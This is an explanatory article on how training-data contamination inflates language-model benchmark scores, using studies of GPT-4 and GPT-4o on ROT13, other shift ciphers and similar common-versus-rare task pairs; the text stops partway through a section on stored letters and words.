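# How training-data contamination inflates language-model benchmark scores, with ROT13 and chess as examples

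## What benchmark contamination is and how it raises a score

Benchmark contamination occurs when a language model's training data includes a benchmark's questions or answers, or equivalent material. A language model is a program that produces text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. If the answers to some questions were in the training data, the model may reproduce them without being able to work them out, and its score then overstates how well it would do on other questions of the same kind. Machine learning researchers had a rule against testing on training data long before language models existed, but it became hard to follow once developers began to train on a large part of the web.

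### What a model learns from and what a benchmark measures

Developers train a language model by having it predict text. They cut each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for every position in the document the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really did come next gets a higher probability. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, write the quantity that training makes as small as possible as

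L = − Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the text and the sum runs over all positions. Nothing in the formula separates general skill from the wording of one particular page. If a page holds a test question followed by its answer, raising the probability of that answer lowers L, exactly as learning a rule of grammar does. And a page that occurs in fifty copies counts fifty times.

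Most of the training text comes from the web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public internet text, some of it gathered by the company's own crawler, along with public and private datasets and text written by other models. For Olmo 3, an open model with published training data, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) puts the main collection at six terabytes, followed by 250 gigabytes of higher-quality text. Developers then use three far smaller sets to turn the raw predictor into an assistant: about 2 million prompts with answers, 260,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Test material can enter at any of these stages.

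A benchmark is a sample of the tasks people might want a model to do. HumanEval, for instance, consists of 164 hand-written programming problems, and a model gets credit for a problem when its program passes the accompanying tests. The problems represent short programming tasks in general, so a score of 80% suggests that the model would succeed on roughly 80% of similar tasks outside the sample. This inference is valid only if the problems are new to the model. A system that only looked up stored answers to the 164 problems would score 100% on HumanEval but could not solve any other problem.

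Anthropic reported an unusually clear example in the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5. A question from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, asked for a probability as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and then for m + n. The correct count is 27,904 cases out of 32,768, which reduces to 109/128, so the answer is 237. The model reached 27,904, wrongly subtracted one, said that 27,903/32,768 was already in lowest terms, and began to add the two numbers. Their sum is 60,671, but the model answered 237. A grader who looked only at the final answer would have marked it correct, although the written working could not have produced it. Anthropic took the mismatch as a sign of memorization.

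### How test questions get into training data

Benchmark questions reach training data most directly through code-hosting sites such as GitHub. A benchmark's makers publish the questions as a file, other researchers copy the file into their own projects, and developers who collect code for training collect the copies too. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) reports a search of GitHub for the text of each HumanEval problem. Every problem appeared at least 43 times, and the median problem 99 times, often in exact copies. These counts are evidence of what a crawler could collect, but they don't show what any one developer kept. Still, a developer who trains on public code would have to remove dozens of copies of each problem to keep it out of the training data.

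Teachers also put test questions in course material, bloggers explain the solutions, and forum users argue over them. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, count such write-ups as a separate mechanism of contamination because they preserve the structure of a problem even where the wording has changed. In the AIME case, for example, Anthropic found rephrased questions, official solutions and model-written answers still in the training data, despite its efforts to remove them.

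Benchmark questions can also enter through smaller, curated training sets, where each question makes up a much larger share of the data than it would among terabytes of web text. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for this later stage of training, 70.7% of HumanEval's problems overlap with Evol CodeAlpaca, a public set of programming exercises, and 30.7% of the MATH benchmark overlaps with Daring-Anteater, another public set. *Tulu 3* also warns that collections of real chatbot conversations can be contaminated, probably because people paste benchmark questions into chatbots to test them. As Matton and colleagues point out, a company that later trains on a sample of its users' conversations may train on those questions too. Reinforcement-learning data can also contain benchmark questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark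 of logic-grid puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

Training data written by models can also contain benchmark problems. In a typical pipeline for programming data, developers collect prompts, have an existing model write solutions and tests, and keep the solutions that pass. Matton and colleagues found many problems in evol-instruct, a popular dataset of this type, that were equivalent to HumanEval problems but worded differently. They could not tell whether benchmark questions had entered the pipeline, for example as samples to imitate, and been reworded, or whether the generator had produced equivalent problems without any leak. The second is possible because there are only so many short, self-contained programming exercises, and a generator that produces a hundred thousand may cover most of them. The effect on a model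 trained on the data is the same in both cases.

Test questions in the training data have the same effect on a score whether they got there by accident or on purpose. Some developers may include them deliberately to climb a leaderboard, and Reddy M and Karmakar list this among the mechanisms of contamination. Matton and colleagues extend the term to choosing among several versions of a model by their benchmark scores. This can also inflate the chosen version's score, but it is better treated as a separate problem because it puts no test questions into the training data.

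Developers try to remove suspected test material before training, a step called decontamination, mostly by matching strings. For longer questions, Anthropic dropped any document that shared more than 40% of its 20-token runs with a benchmark. Such a filter catches copies, but it can miss a document whose formatting has changed, and a thorough rewording shares hardly any 20-token runs with the original.

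### Exact duplicates, semantic duplicates and task exposure

How much a piece of training text inflates a score depends on how close the text is to the test question. Suppose a benchmark contains this invented question: "A floor has 84 tiles in rows of 7. A builder lifts out every third row. How many tiles are left?" There are 12 rows and the builder removes 4, so the remaining 8 rows contain 8 × 7 = 56 tiles. The training data might contain any of the following.

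| Relation to the test question | Text in the training data | What a correct answer on the test then requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | "17) A floor has 84 tiles in rows of 7. A builder lifts out every third row. How many tiles are left? Answer: 56." | Recall of one passage |
| Semantic duplicate | "An orchard's 84 trees stand 7 to a row. Frost kills rows 3, 6, 9 and 12. How many trees survive? Of 12 rows 8 remain, so 56." | The same calculation under a different story |
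| Task exposure | "A library has 5 shelves of 30 books and lends out 40. How many remain? 110." (And thousands of other short word problems.) | A new calculation by familiar methods |

An exact duplicate is a training text that contains a test question word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate has different wording, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. Spiesberger and colleagues call contamination by semantic duplicates soft contamination. One of their examples concerns MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises. The task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into one plain list. Olmo 3's training data includes a function that does the same job by a different method, with different variable names and its own explanatory comments, so no string filter would match it to the test question.

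Some pairs are harder to classify as exact or semantic duplicates. *ReMaRL* (2026) reports a training problem in a public reinforcement-learning set that matches problem 117 of HumanEval. Both require a function that picks out the words with a given number of consonants, and both use the example "Mary had a little lamb". The questions are nearly exact duplicates, but the solutions use different code and are clearly semantic duplicates.

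At the other end, semantic duplicates are hard to distinguish from practice. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a duplicate when it states the same task as the test question, states a more general task that includes it, or supplies the key insight. They say this broad definition admits texts that other definitions exclude. It is still reasonable, because the effect on the score depends on whether the training text makes the test question solvable. But a reader comparing two estimates of how common contamination is should first check what each one includes.

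Task exposure means training on many examples of the same kind of task as the test, but not on the test questions themselves. A model has had task exposure if its training data contains many chess games, or many messages in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, describe three ways developers do this. Some add question-and-answer material to the first stage of training, some rewrite ordinary text to resemble a test, and some choose the mixture of training data that gives the best benchmark scores. They argue that none of this is malpractice. A developer who wants a model to answer questions has good reason to train it to do so.

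*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes "domain-level" contamination, in which the training material comes from the same source as the test. This happens, for example, when someone splits a benchmark at random and trains a model on one half. By the definitions above, this is a very concentrated form of task exposure. It should be kept separate from leaked questions because the two undermine different claims. If a model has the exact question in its training data, a correct answer is poor evidence that it could solve another. If it has only had practice, a correct answer does show that it can solve new questions of that type, but it remains unclear whether the ability extends to other types, and whether a rival model with a lower score is less capable or has just had less practice.

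### The arithmetic of a contaminated score

Let c be the share of a benchmark's questions that leaked into the training data. The score is then

score = c × (accuracy on leaked questions) + (1 − c) × (accuracy on the rest).

For example, a benchmark might have 1,000 questions, 200 of which leaked into the training data, so that c = 0.2. A model that answers 95% of the leaked questions and 60% of the others correctly gets 190 + 480 = 670 right, a score of 67%. If it would also have answered 60% of the leaked questions correctly without the leak, its score would have been 60%, so contamination added 7 points.

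Everything hangs on that "if". Inflation is the difference between the actual score and the score that the same model would have got without the leak. Chai and colleagues define it in this way, as a gap between a contaminated model and a clean one. Write b for the accuracy that the model would have had on the leaked questions without the leak. Provided the leak changes nothing on the other 800 questions, those cancel out and

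inflation = c × (accuracy on leaked questions − b).

An evaluator can observe the 95% and the 60%. Nobody can observe b by testing the contaminated model, and it need not be anywhere near 60%:

| b: accuracy on the 200 questions without the leak | Score without the leak | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (leaked questions harder than the rest) | 56% | 11 points |
| 60% (equally hard) | 60% | 7 points |
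| 80% (easier) | 64% | 3 points |
| 95% (much easier; the leak made no difference) | 67% | none |

Leaked questions probably differ from the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a programming-competition site that rates each problem's difficulty, and found them more often for the easier problems, as one would expect because simple tasks recur in many places. Hard problems could also leak more often in some cases, since a notoriously hard problem may attract more discussion and more published solutions than a dull one.

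StarCoderBase, a programming model that scored 30.5% on HumanEval, is a real example. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) found close matches in its training data for 18.9% of the problems, even though that data had already been through a string filter. When they removed those problems, the model's score fell to 22.6%. It had solved 50 of 164 problems overall and 30 of the 133 without a match, and therefore 20 of the 31 with one, or about 65%. Contamination probably explains only part of the 7.9-point drop, because problems whose solutions appear in other people's code are quite likely to be easy, and the model could have solved some of those 20 anyway. If it could have solved 12 of the 31 unaided, contamination accounts for 8 problems, or a little under 5 points.

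Reddy M and Karmakar estimate the gain from contamination by multiplying a model's accuracy, the share of contaminated questions and a constant of 0.4. For science and engineering questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, that gives 0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4, or about 5 points. The constant replaces the comparison with b, so the result is an assumption about inflation. The 18.1% is the share of questions they found through a web search, which may differ from the share in any model's training data. Measuring b directly requires training two copies of a model, one with the leaked questions and one without, and giving both the same test. Chai and colleagues did this with small open models, but few outsiders could do it with a leading commercial model.

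In experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on rewordings of some of a benchmark's questions could also raise accuracy on its other questions. If this happens in the worked example, the 60% accuracy on the questions that did not leak is itself too high, and an evaluator who deletes all 200 leaked questions still gets an inflated score on the remaining 800.

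## How models score on ROT13 and the other shift ciphers

Nobody can observe how a contaminated model would have scored without the leak, but shift ciphers allow a related comparison. All 25 follow the same rule, but web pages discuss a few of them far more often than the rest, so a researcher can compare a model's scores on a common cipher and a rare one that is just as simple. In 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, decoded 51 of 100 sentences written in ROT13 and only 2 of the same 100 sentences in ROT2.

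### One rule with 25 settings

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. In rot-2, every letter of "Meet me at noon" moves two places, so M becomes O and e becomes g. In rot-13, every letter moves thirteen places, so M, the 13th letter, becomes Z, the 26th. The letter t is the 20th, and 20 + 13 = 33 is past the end of the alphabet, so subtracting 26 gives the 7th letter, g.

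| Cipher | M | e | t | a | n | o | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rot-2 | O | g | v | c | p | q | Oggv og cv pqqp |
| rot-13 | Z | r | g | n | a | b | Zrrg zr ng abba |

If A is 0, B is 1 and so on up to Z, which is 25, then the rule for encoding a letter x with shift k is

y = (x + k) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26. Decoding subtracts k instead of adding it. The number k is the only thing that changes from one shift cipher to another, and a program of a few lines can decode all of them. A person who can decode rot-13 by counting along the alphabet can also decode rot-2, and will probably be quicker at it.

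In ROT13, unlike the other shift ciphers, moving a letter forward or back gives the same result, because 13 is half of the alphabet's 26 letters. Encoding a message twice therefore restores the original.

### Why a few shifts are common online

People use ROT13 to hide text that a reader may not want to see yet. In the early 1980s, people on Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, used it to encode offensive jokes and puzzle answers. The entry *rot13* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, compares the cipher to a sealed wrapper that the reader must choose to open, and gives "Gur ohgyre qvq vg!" as the encoding of "The butler did it!" Most Usenet programs had a ROT13 command. Applying the cipher twice restores the original text, so the same command could hide or reveal a message. Members of some puzzle forums still post hints in ROT13.

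Rot-1 and rot-3 are more common than shifts such as rot-2 or rot-8 for a different reason. They often appear in tutorials on ciphers, as Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy note in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024). A shift of one is the simplest to demonstrate. Julius Caesar used a shift of three, which is why many writers call any shift cipher a Caesar cipher and use three in their examples.

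In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues estimated how common each shift is in C4, a large public collection of web text. They searched for "shift cipher", "Caesar cipher", every name from rot-1 to rot-25 and phrases such as "the next letter in the alphabet". They removed false matches by hand, such as references to a gene called ROT2, and counted each document once. Rot-13 was by far the most common shift, followed by rot-1 and rot-3. It was about 60 times as common as rot-2 and more than 100 times as common as rot-12.

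These figures count documents that discuss a shift, whether or not they contain any encoded text. McCoy and colleagues also tried searching for the encoded forms of common words, but too many of these had other meanings. For example, "stop" becomes "rsno" in rot-25, and RSNO is also the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. Relating the counts to a model's score also requires assuming that C4 resembles the model's training data, which OpenAI has not published for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The ratio of 60 to 1 is therefore rough, but even if it were five times too high, rot-13 would still be discussed far more often than rot-2.

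### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on all 25 shifts

The test used 100 sentences from Global Voices, an online news service. McCoy and colleagues wanted predictable sentences, so they used GPT-2, an older language model, to rank the candidates by their least predictable token. They took the first 100 that were grammatical, had no unusual names and did not mention violence, death or sex. One was "But this time, there may also be another reason." The sentences averaged just under 100 characters. The researchers encoded each sentence with every shift from 1 to 25, which gave 2,500 messages.

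McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each prompt, they named the shift, explained that the cipher moves each letter forward that many positions in the alphabet, and gave one solved example, which for rot-13 was "Fgnl urer!" for "Stay here!" The example also showed that capitalization and punctuation don't change. The model then had to decode a new message without writing any intermediate steps.

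| Shift | Frequency in C4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rot-1 | One of the three commonest | 0% | 82% |
| rot-2 | About 1/60 of rot-13 | 0% | 2% |
| rot-3 | One of the three commonest | 0% | 76% |
| rot-13 | Commonest | 21% | 51% |
| Each of the other 21 | Rare | 0% | Under 3% |

GPT-4 got 82 sentences right on rot-1 and 76 on rot-3, but only 2 on rot-2. The size of the shift cannot explain these scores. Smaller shifts need less counting, so if counting were the obstacle, a model that could handle rot-3 could also handle rot-2.

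GPT-4's wrong answers were much too far from the right ones for the gap to be just small differences in per-letter accuracy, magnified by scoring that rejected a sentence for a single wrong letter. Such scoring can have a large effect. If a model got each of the roughly 80 letters in a sentence right with probability p, independently of the others, it would get the whole sentence right with probability p⁸⁰, which is about one half for p = 0.992 and only 2% for p = 0.952. But McCoy and colleagues counted how many single-character changes it would take to turn each answer into the correct sentence, and the average was 3.4 for rot-13 and 68.4 for rot-10, a rare shift, in sentences of about 100 characters. Given the sentence about "another reason" in rot-8, GPT-4 answered "Say what you, think and then be silent." Short messages did not help much. Prabhakar and colleagues later gave the same version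 of GPT-4 single words of seven letters, and for most shifts it got none of them right when it had to answer directly.

Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did much better on rot-1 and rot-3. With 100 sentences per shift, each score has a chance error of about 4 or 5 points, which could explain the 6-point difference between rot-1 and rot-3 but not their differences of 25 and 31 points from rot-13. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents from C4. Rot-13 appears mainly in forums and the other two mainly in explanatory text, so a collection with fewer forum posts would have relatively less rot-13. The kind of document might also matter, because a tutorial usually prints a message beside its encoding, while someone hiding a spoiler has good reason to omit the plain text. One tutorial could therefore teach a model more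 about decoding than several forum posts, though nobody has tested this. These explanations do not work for GPT-3.5, which scored 21% on rot-13 and zero on rot-1 and rot-3. Frequency in C4 separates the three shifts on which at least one model had some success from the 22 on which neither did, but it does not predict the order of scores within the three.

The rule, the sentences and the wording of the prompt were the same for every shift, apart from the cipher's name and solved example, so unclear instructions or difficult sentences would have lowered all 25 scores. The shifts did differ in frequency, and accuracy was higher on the more common ones. This is still a correlation, because McCoy and colleagues did not train a model on more rot-2 to see whether its score would rise. Explaining why practice on one shift carries over so poorly to another also requires separate evidence.

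Practice with ROT13 is the more likely explanation for the higher rot-13 score, which is not evidence that any test sentence was in the training data. GPT-4 may well have seen some of the Global Voices articles, but the same 100 sentences were the correct answers for every shift, so having seen them would have helped with rot-2 as much as with rot-13. McCoy and colleagues say their conclusions would not change if the models had seen them. To raise the rot-13 score alone, the training data would have had to contain these sentences in ROT13, and nobody has reported finding any there. In benchmark terms, practice with the cipher is task exposure, not an exact or semantic duplicate.

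A score of 51% is therefore a fair estimate of how well the GPT-4 of 2023 would decode other ROT13 messages of this kind when asked for a direct answer, but a very poor estimate of how well it would decode shift ciphers in general. On a benchmark called "shift ciphers", it would have scored 51% if the benchmark contained only ROT13, 2% if it contained only rot-2, and between 8% and 10% if it contained all 25 shifts in equal shares. All three versions could have used sentences that had never been published.

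The results also depend on the model and how it is prompted. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, claims only that some tasks are harder than others for a language model, not that any is impossible. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored about the same on rot-12 as on rot-13 when the sentences were predictable.

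### Other pairs of common and rare tasks

If frequency affects scores on ciphers, it should also affect scores on other tasks with a common and a rare version. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on several such pairs. These are its scores on four of them.

| Common version | Rare version | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a sentence into Pig Latin | Put a sentence into "Boar Etruscan" | 39% | 13% |
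| Compute (9/5)x + 32 | Compute (7/5)x + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | Join the second letters of seven words | 76% | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 80% | 32% |

Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the consonants at the front of a word to the end and adds "ay", so that "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". McCoy and colleagues invented Boar Etruscan, which does the same but adds "uv", giving "ogsfruv". They also compared four versions of Pig Latin, which add "way", "ay", "yay" or "hay" to words that begin with a vowel. In the Pile, another public collection of text, they found 68, 46, 26 and 8 instances of these versions, respectively. GPT-4's accuracy rose with the frequency of the version, from 23% to 42%, although the versions differ by only one letter in those words. When the task was to turn Pig Latin back into English,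 the version made no significant difference. One likely reason is that a model can remove an unfamiliar ending without having learned to produce it.

The acronym test had the same correct answers whether the model had to combine the first or the second letters of a list of words, so the answers were equally familiar in both versions. When asked to combine the second letters of "aplenty maestro precept strayed figment megaton ascetic", which spell PARTIES, GPT-4 wrote PLEEGET. It answered correctly when the first letters of the words spelled PARTIES.

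The formula (9/5)x + 32 converts a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. This pair is harder to interpret than the others because web pages contain the answers as well as the method. Many weather reports and recipes print a Celsius temperature next to its Fahrenheit equivalent, so a model could reproduce the Fahrenheit value without calculating it. McCoy and colleagues drew their inputs from the whole numbers between 0 and 999, most of which are far above any temperature in a weather report, so recall probably explains only part of the 33%. The result may therefore reflect both practice with the formula and repetition of memorized answers.

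The phrase "in alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common in C4 as "in reverse alphabetical order", and GPT-4's scores on the two tasks are 48 points apart. Sorting numbers served as a control, because "in descending order" is only about 1.5 times as common as "in ascending order". GPT-4 scored 80% on descending order and 82% on ascending order, so reversing the sort made little difference to its score when both directions were familiar. A gap here too would have counted against McCoy and colleagues' explanation.

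### GPT-4o on shifts 3, 6, 9 and 12

In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) built a benchmark from shift ciphers because it is easy to make new questions of the same difficulty by encoding new phrases. In their view, this means a model can't prepare by memorizing the test. They used 25 phrases of real English words, such as "good deeds bring joy", and 25 strings of nonsense, such as "olksad twuqwej", each with shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Models had to encode and decode them, and the answers had to match exactly.

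OpenAI's GPT-4o was the only model Musawi and Lu tested in December 2024 that had much success. The smaller open models, from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, failed almost completely. The table gives GPT-4o's scores for encoding and decoding together, first with no limits on the form of its response and then with a prompt that asked for only the answer.

| Shift | Real words, free answer | Real words, answer only | Nonsense, free answer | Nonsense, answer only |
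|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 64% | 16% | 10% |
| 6 | 40% | 11% | 20% | 0% |
| 9 | 34% | 4% | 18% | 2% |
| 12 | 36% | 11% | 20% | 0% |

With real words, a shift of 3 was at least twice as easy for GPT-4o as any of the other three shifts tested. Musawi and Lu attribute this to contamination because a shift of 3 is more common in web text, a claim for which they cite McCoy and colleagues. They also asked six models whether they knew the Caesar cipher, and four used a shift of 3 in their replies. Three was also the smallest shift tested, so their design alone cannot show whether it was easier because it was familiar or because it was short. But the scores did not keep falling as the shift grew (they were about the same for 12 as for 9), and GPT-4's failure on rot-2 had already made counting an unlikely explanation.

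On nonsense strings, GPT-4o's advantage at a shift of 3 disappeared with free answers, where it scored 16%, against 18% to 20% at the other shifts. A small advantage remained in the answer-only condition. If practice had taught the model to move letters three places particularly well, the advantage should have carried over to any string of letters. Musawi and Lu suggest that the model had memorized the encoded forms of particular English words, such as "jrrg" for "good".

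The encoding scores are better evidence that GPT-4o memorized encoded words than the combined encoding and decoding scores are. In decoding, a model that recovers a few letters of a real phrase can guess the rest, so real words have an advantage over nonsense at every shift. In encoding, the correct output is gibberish even when the input is English, so guessing a sensible phrase doesn't help. With a shift of 3, GPT-4o correctly encoded 64% of the real phrases but only 4% of the nonsense strings, or one out of 25. With a shift of 6 or 9, it encoded none of the real phrases correctly. It did well only when both the shift and the words were familiar, as one would expect if it had stored encoded words. However, the numbers are small, and real words also divide into tokens differently from nonsense.

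GPT-4o could state the rule but often failed to apply it. In one version of the prompt, Musawi and Lu asked it to write out a table of letter substitutions and then give the answer. Its tables were entirely correct, but only 2% of its answers were right with a shift of 9. In another version, they asked for a Python function and then the answer. Every function ran and gave the correct output, while GPT-4o's own answers were often wrong. Musawi and Lu take this as a sign that the model had memorized the tables and the code as well. It could equally mean that GPT-4o had learned the rule but could not carry it out reliably within its answer, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Adding fifty solved examples to the prompt, which together covered the whole alphabet, made almost no difference to the score on the three rarer shifts.

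Musawi and Lu did not examine any training data, and they use "contamination" to mean more than leaked questions. If GPT-4o had learned encoded words such as "jrrg" from tutorials, it could have assembled some of the answers from them. This is closer to task exposure than to a semantic duplicate, because knowing one encoded word is not enough to encode a four-word phrase. Writing a new phrase for every test prevents a model from recalling the whole answer, but if the phrase consists of common words and the shift is 3, the model can still benefit from what people have written about Caesar's cipher.

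## Why ciphers of equal difficulty get different scores

Several things could make a model better at ROT13 than at rot-2. It may have stored which letters or words correspond under a common shift. It may also produce likely text instead of correct text, make small errors that add up over a message, or mishandle individual letters because it processes text in tokens. The 2023 tests of GPT-4 used the same correct sentences for every shift, so a bias toward likely text cannot by itself explain why the model scored higher on some shifts than on others. Practice with particular shifts probably created the gap, and the bias toward likely text probably widened it.

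### The preference for likely text

McCoy and colleagues tested this preference by keeping the cipher fixed at ROT13 and changing the sentences. They used another language model to replace some words in the 100 news sentences with less likely ones of the same length that still fit the grammar. They then shuffled the words of each new sentence, except the first and last. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones. The encoded versions were about equally improbable as strings of letters, so the difference came from how probable the decoded sentences were.

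McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule, which here takes the form

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right is how well the encoded message fits a candidate answer, and the second is how common that answer is in text generally. For a perfect decoder, only one answer fits, so how common it is doesn't matter. A model that knows the cipher imperfectly gives several candidates some weight, so the second factor can determine which one it chooses. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave much as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does.

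Suppose a one-word message decodes to the nonsense word "staz". A model's decoding of the letters favors "staz" over "stay" by 9 to 1, but "stay" is 100 times as common in ordinary text.

| Candidate | Fit to the letters | Prior frequency | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| staz (correct) | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9/109, about 8% |
| stay | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100/109, about 92% |

The model will probably output "stay", even though its decoding of the letters favored the correct word, "staz". If it had learned the cipher well enough for the letters to favor "staz" by 10,000 to 1, it would output "staz" with a probability of 99%. The same bias toward likely text therefore causes many more errors on a cipher that the model has learned poorly.

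McCoy and colleagues took sentences from the news, changed one word in each to a similar but implausible one, so that "a bridge of their own" became "a bridge of their owl", and encoded the result in ROT13. When decoding these sentences, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the plausible word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 turned "otters" into "others" and "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". With ROT10, which it had barely learned, its answers often had nothing to do with the message. One was "We are what we repeatedly do", a saying usually attributed to Aristotle, and another was the start of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" soliloquy.

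The clearest sign of this preference may be the difference between GPT-4's decoding and encoding scores. In ROT13 these are the same operation, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and encoded only 21% of them. Guessing a partly recovered word could help only in decoding, where the correct output was English. Part of the difference might also come from the training data, if it contained more examples of decoding than of encoding.

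Names are an example of unlikely text. *CipherBank* (2025), a benchmark of encrypted messages, sorts models' errors by type. In four of its breakdowns for ROT13, wrongly decoded names were the largest class, making up 38% to 58% of all errors. Missing or extra characters were the largest class in a fifth breakdown, and failures of reasoning were the largest in a sixth. Names are easy to get wrong because the surrounding sentence gives little help with their spelling.

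### Errors that add up over letters and steps

Scoring whole sentences magnifies small differences in accuracy per letter. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of letters right will get about 61% of 50-letter sentences right, while one that gets 90% of letters right will get only about 0.5%. GPT-4's direct answers on rare shifts were too far from the correct text for this to be the main explanation, but the effect becomes important when a model works through the letters one at a time.

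Prabhakar and colleagues studied that case with single words. Each word had seven letters, split into one three-letter token and one four-letter token. They ranked the words by the probability GPT-2 gave them and chose five bins, from common words such as "shrines" and "paywall" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They then encoded 100 words from each bin with all 25 shifts, which made 12,500 problems, and gave them to GPT-4 with different instructions.

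When GPT-4 had to answer directly, it scored zero on most shifts. When it first wrote out each encoded letter with its decoded equivalent, a form of chain of thought, its average rose to 32%. In a third prompt, Prabhakar and colleagues supplied a table of the alphabet and asked GPT-4 to turn each letter into a number, subtract the shift and turn the result back into a letter. This worked better than the second prompt but was still far from perfect. Finally, they replaced the letters with numbers in both the message and the answer. The calculation was equivalent, and GPT-4 did it almost perfectly. It could evidently do the arithmetic that a shift cipher needs, so its errors must have come from something about letters and words.

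A model that got each letter right about 85% of the time, with independent errors, would average 32% on seven-letter words but get only about 0.03% of 50-letter messages completely right. A model can therefore get most letters right and still fail nearly every sentence. The calculation is only an illustration, since GPT-4's errors were not independent because a guess at the whole word can correct several letters at once.

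The scores also depended on the size of the shift. They fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered as it approached 25. Prabhakar and colleagues explain the recovery by supposing that GPT-4 could go either way around the alphabet. A shift of 25 takes 25 steps back but only one step forward, so the number of steps for a shift k is the smaller of k and 26 − k. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, a seven-letter word would come out right with these probabilities:

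| Shift | Steps per letter | Steps per word | Whole word right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 25 | 1 | 7 | 93% |
| 6 or 20 | 6 | 42 | 66% |
| 12 or 14 | 12 | 84 | 43% |
| 13 | 13 | 91 | 40% |

The model would have to carry out these steps internally for each letter it writes, and the 99% is only an illustration. But GPT-4's errors support the idea of two directions. For shifts from 20 to 23, it often produced the letters that shifting in the opposite direction would give. With rot-20, for instance, it tended to decode as if the shift were 6.

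Accuracy jumped at rot-13, both with the letter-by-letter prompt and with the one that used numbers for the letters. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends. If only counting mattered, rot-13 would be the hardest shift, since it is the farthest from A in both directions. The jump at 13 is better evidence for the effect of practice than high scores on rot-1 and rot-3, because those shifts are easy as well as common.

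Prabhakar and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the odds of a correct answer. Their regression for GPT-4 had five predictors.

| Predictor | What an effect would indicate | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct word | Preference for likely text | Yes |
| Frequency of the shift in C4 | Memorization of common shifts | Yes |
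| Smaller of k and 26 − k | Errors in counting by the shorter way | Yes |
| k itself | Errors in counting in one direction | Yes |
| Probability of the encoded word | (Control) | No |

All four significant effects had p-values below 10⁻¹⁵, meaning that chance alone would almost never produce such results if the factor had no effect. For the frequency of the shift, the p-value overstates the evidence. Frequency varies only between the 25 shifts, so testing thousands of words does not provide thousands of independent tests of its effect. The estimate also depends heavily on rot-13, which is much more common than the other shifts. These problems don't apply to the probability of the correct word, which varies between words within every shift.

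GPT-4 benefited from working step by step only when it wrote the letters down. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, its accuracy fell back to roughly the level of a direct answer. Errors in the prompt's worked example made little difference. GPT-4 seems to have used the example as a guide to format and built the final word from the letters it had written itself.

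### Stored letters and stored words

GPT-4's final answer did not always match the letters it wrote in its steps. The counts below are from Prabhakar and colleagues, who compared the steps with the answers for rot-4 and rot-13, using 100 likely and 100 unlikely words for each cipher.

| Words and shift | All letters in the steps right | Final answer right | Final answer right despite wrong steps |
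|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, rot-4 | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| Likely, rot-13 | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| Unlikely, rot-4 | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| Unlikely, rot-13 | 16 | 26 | 19 |

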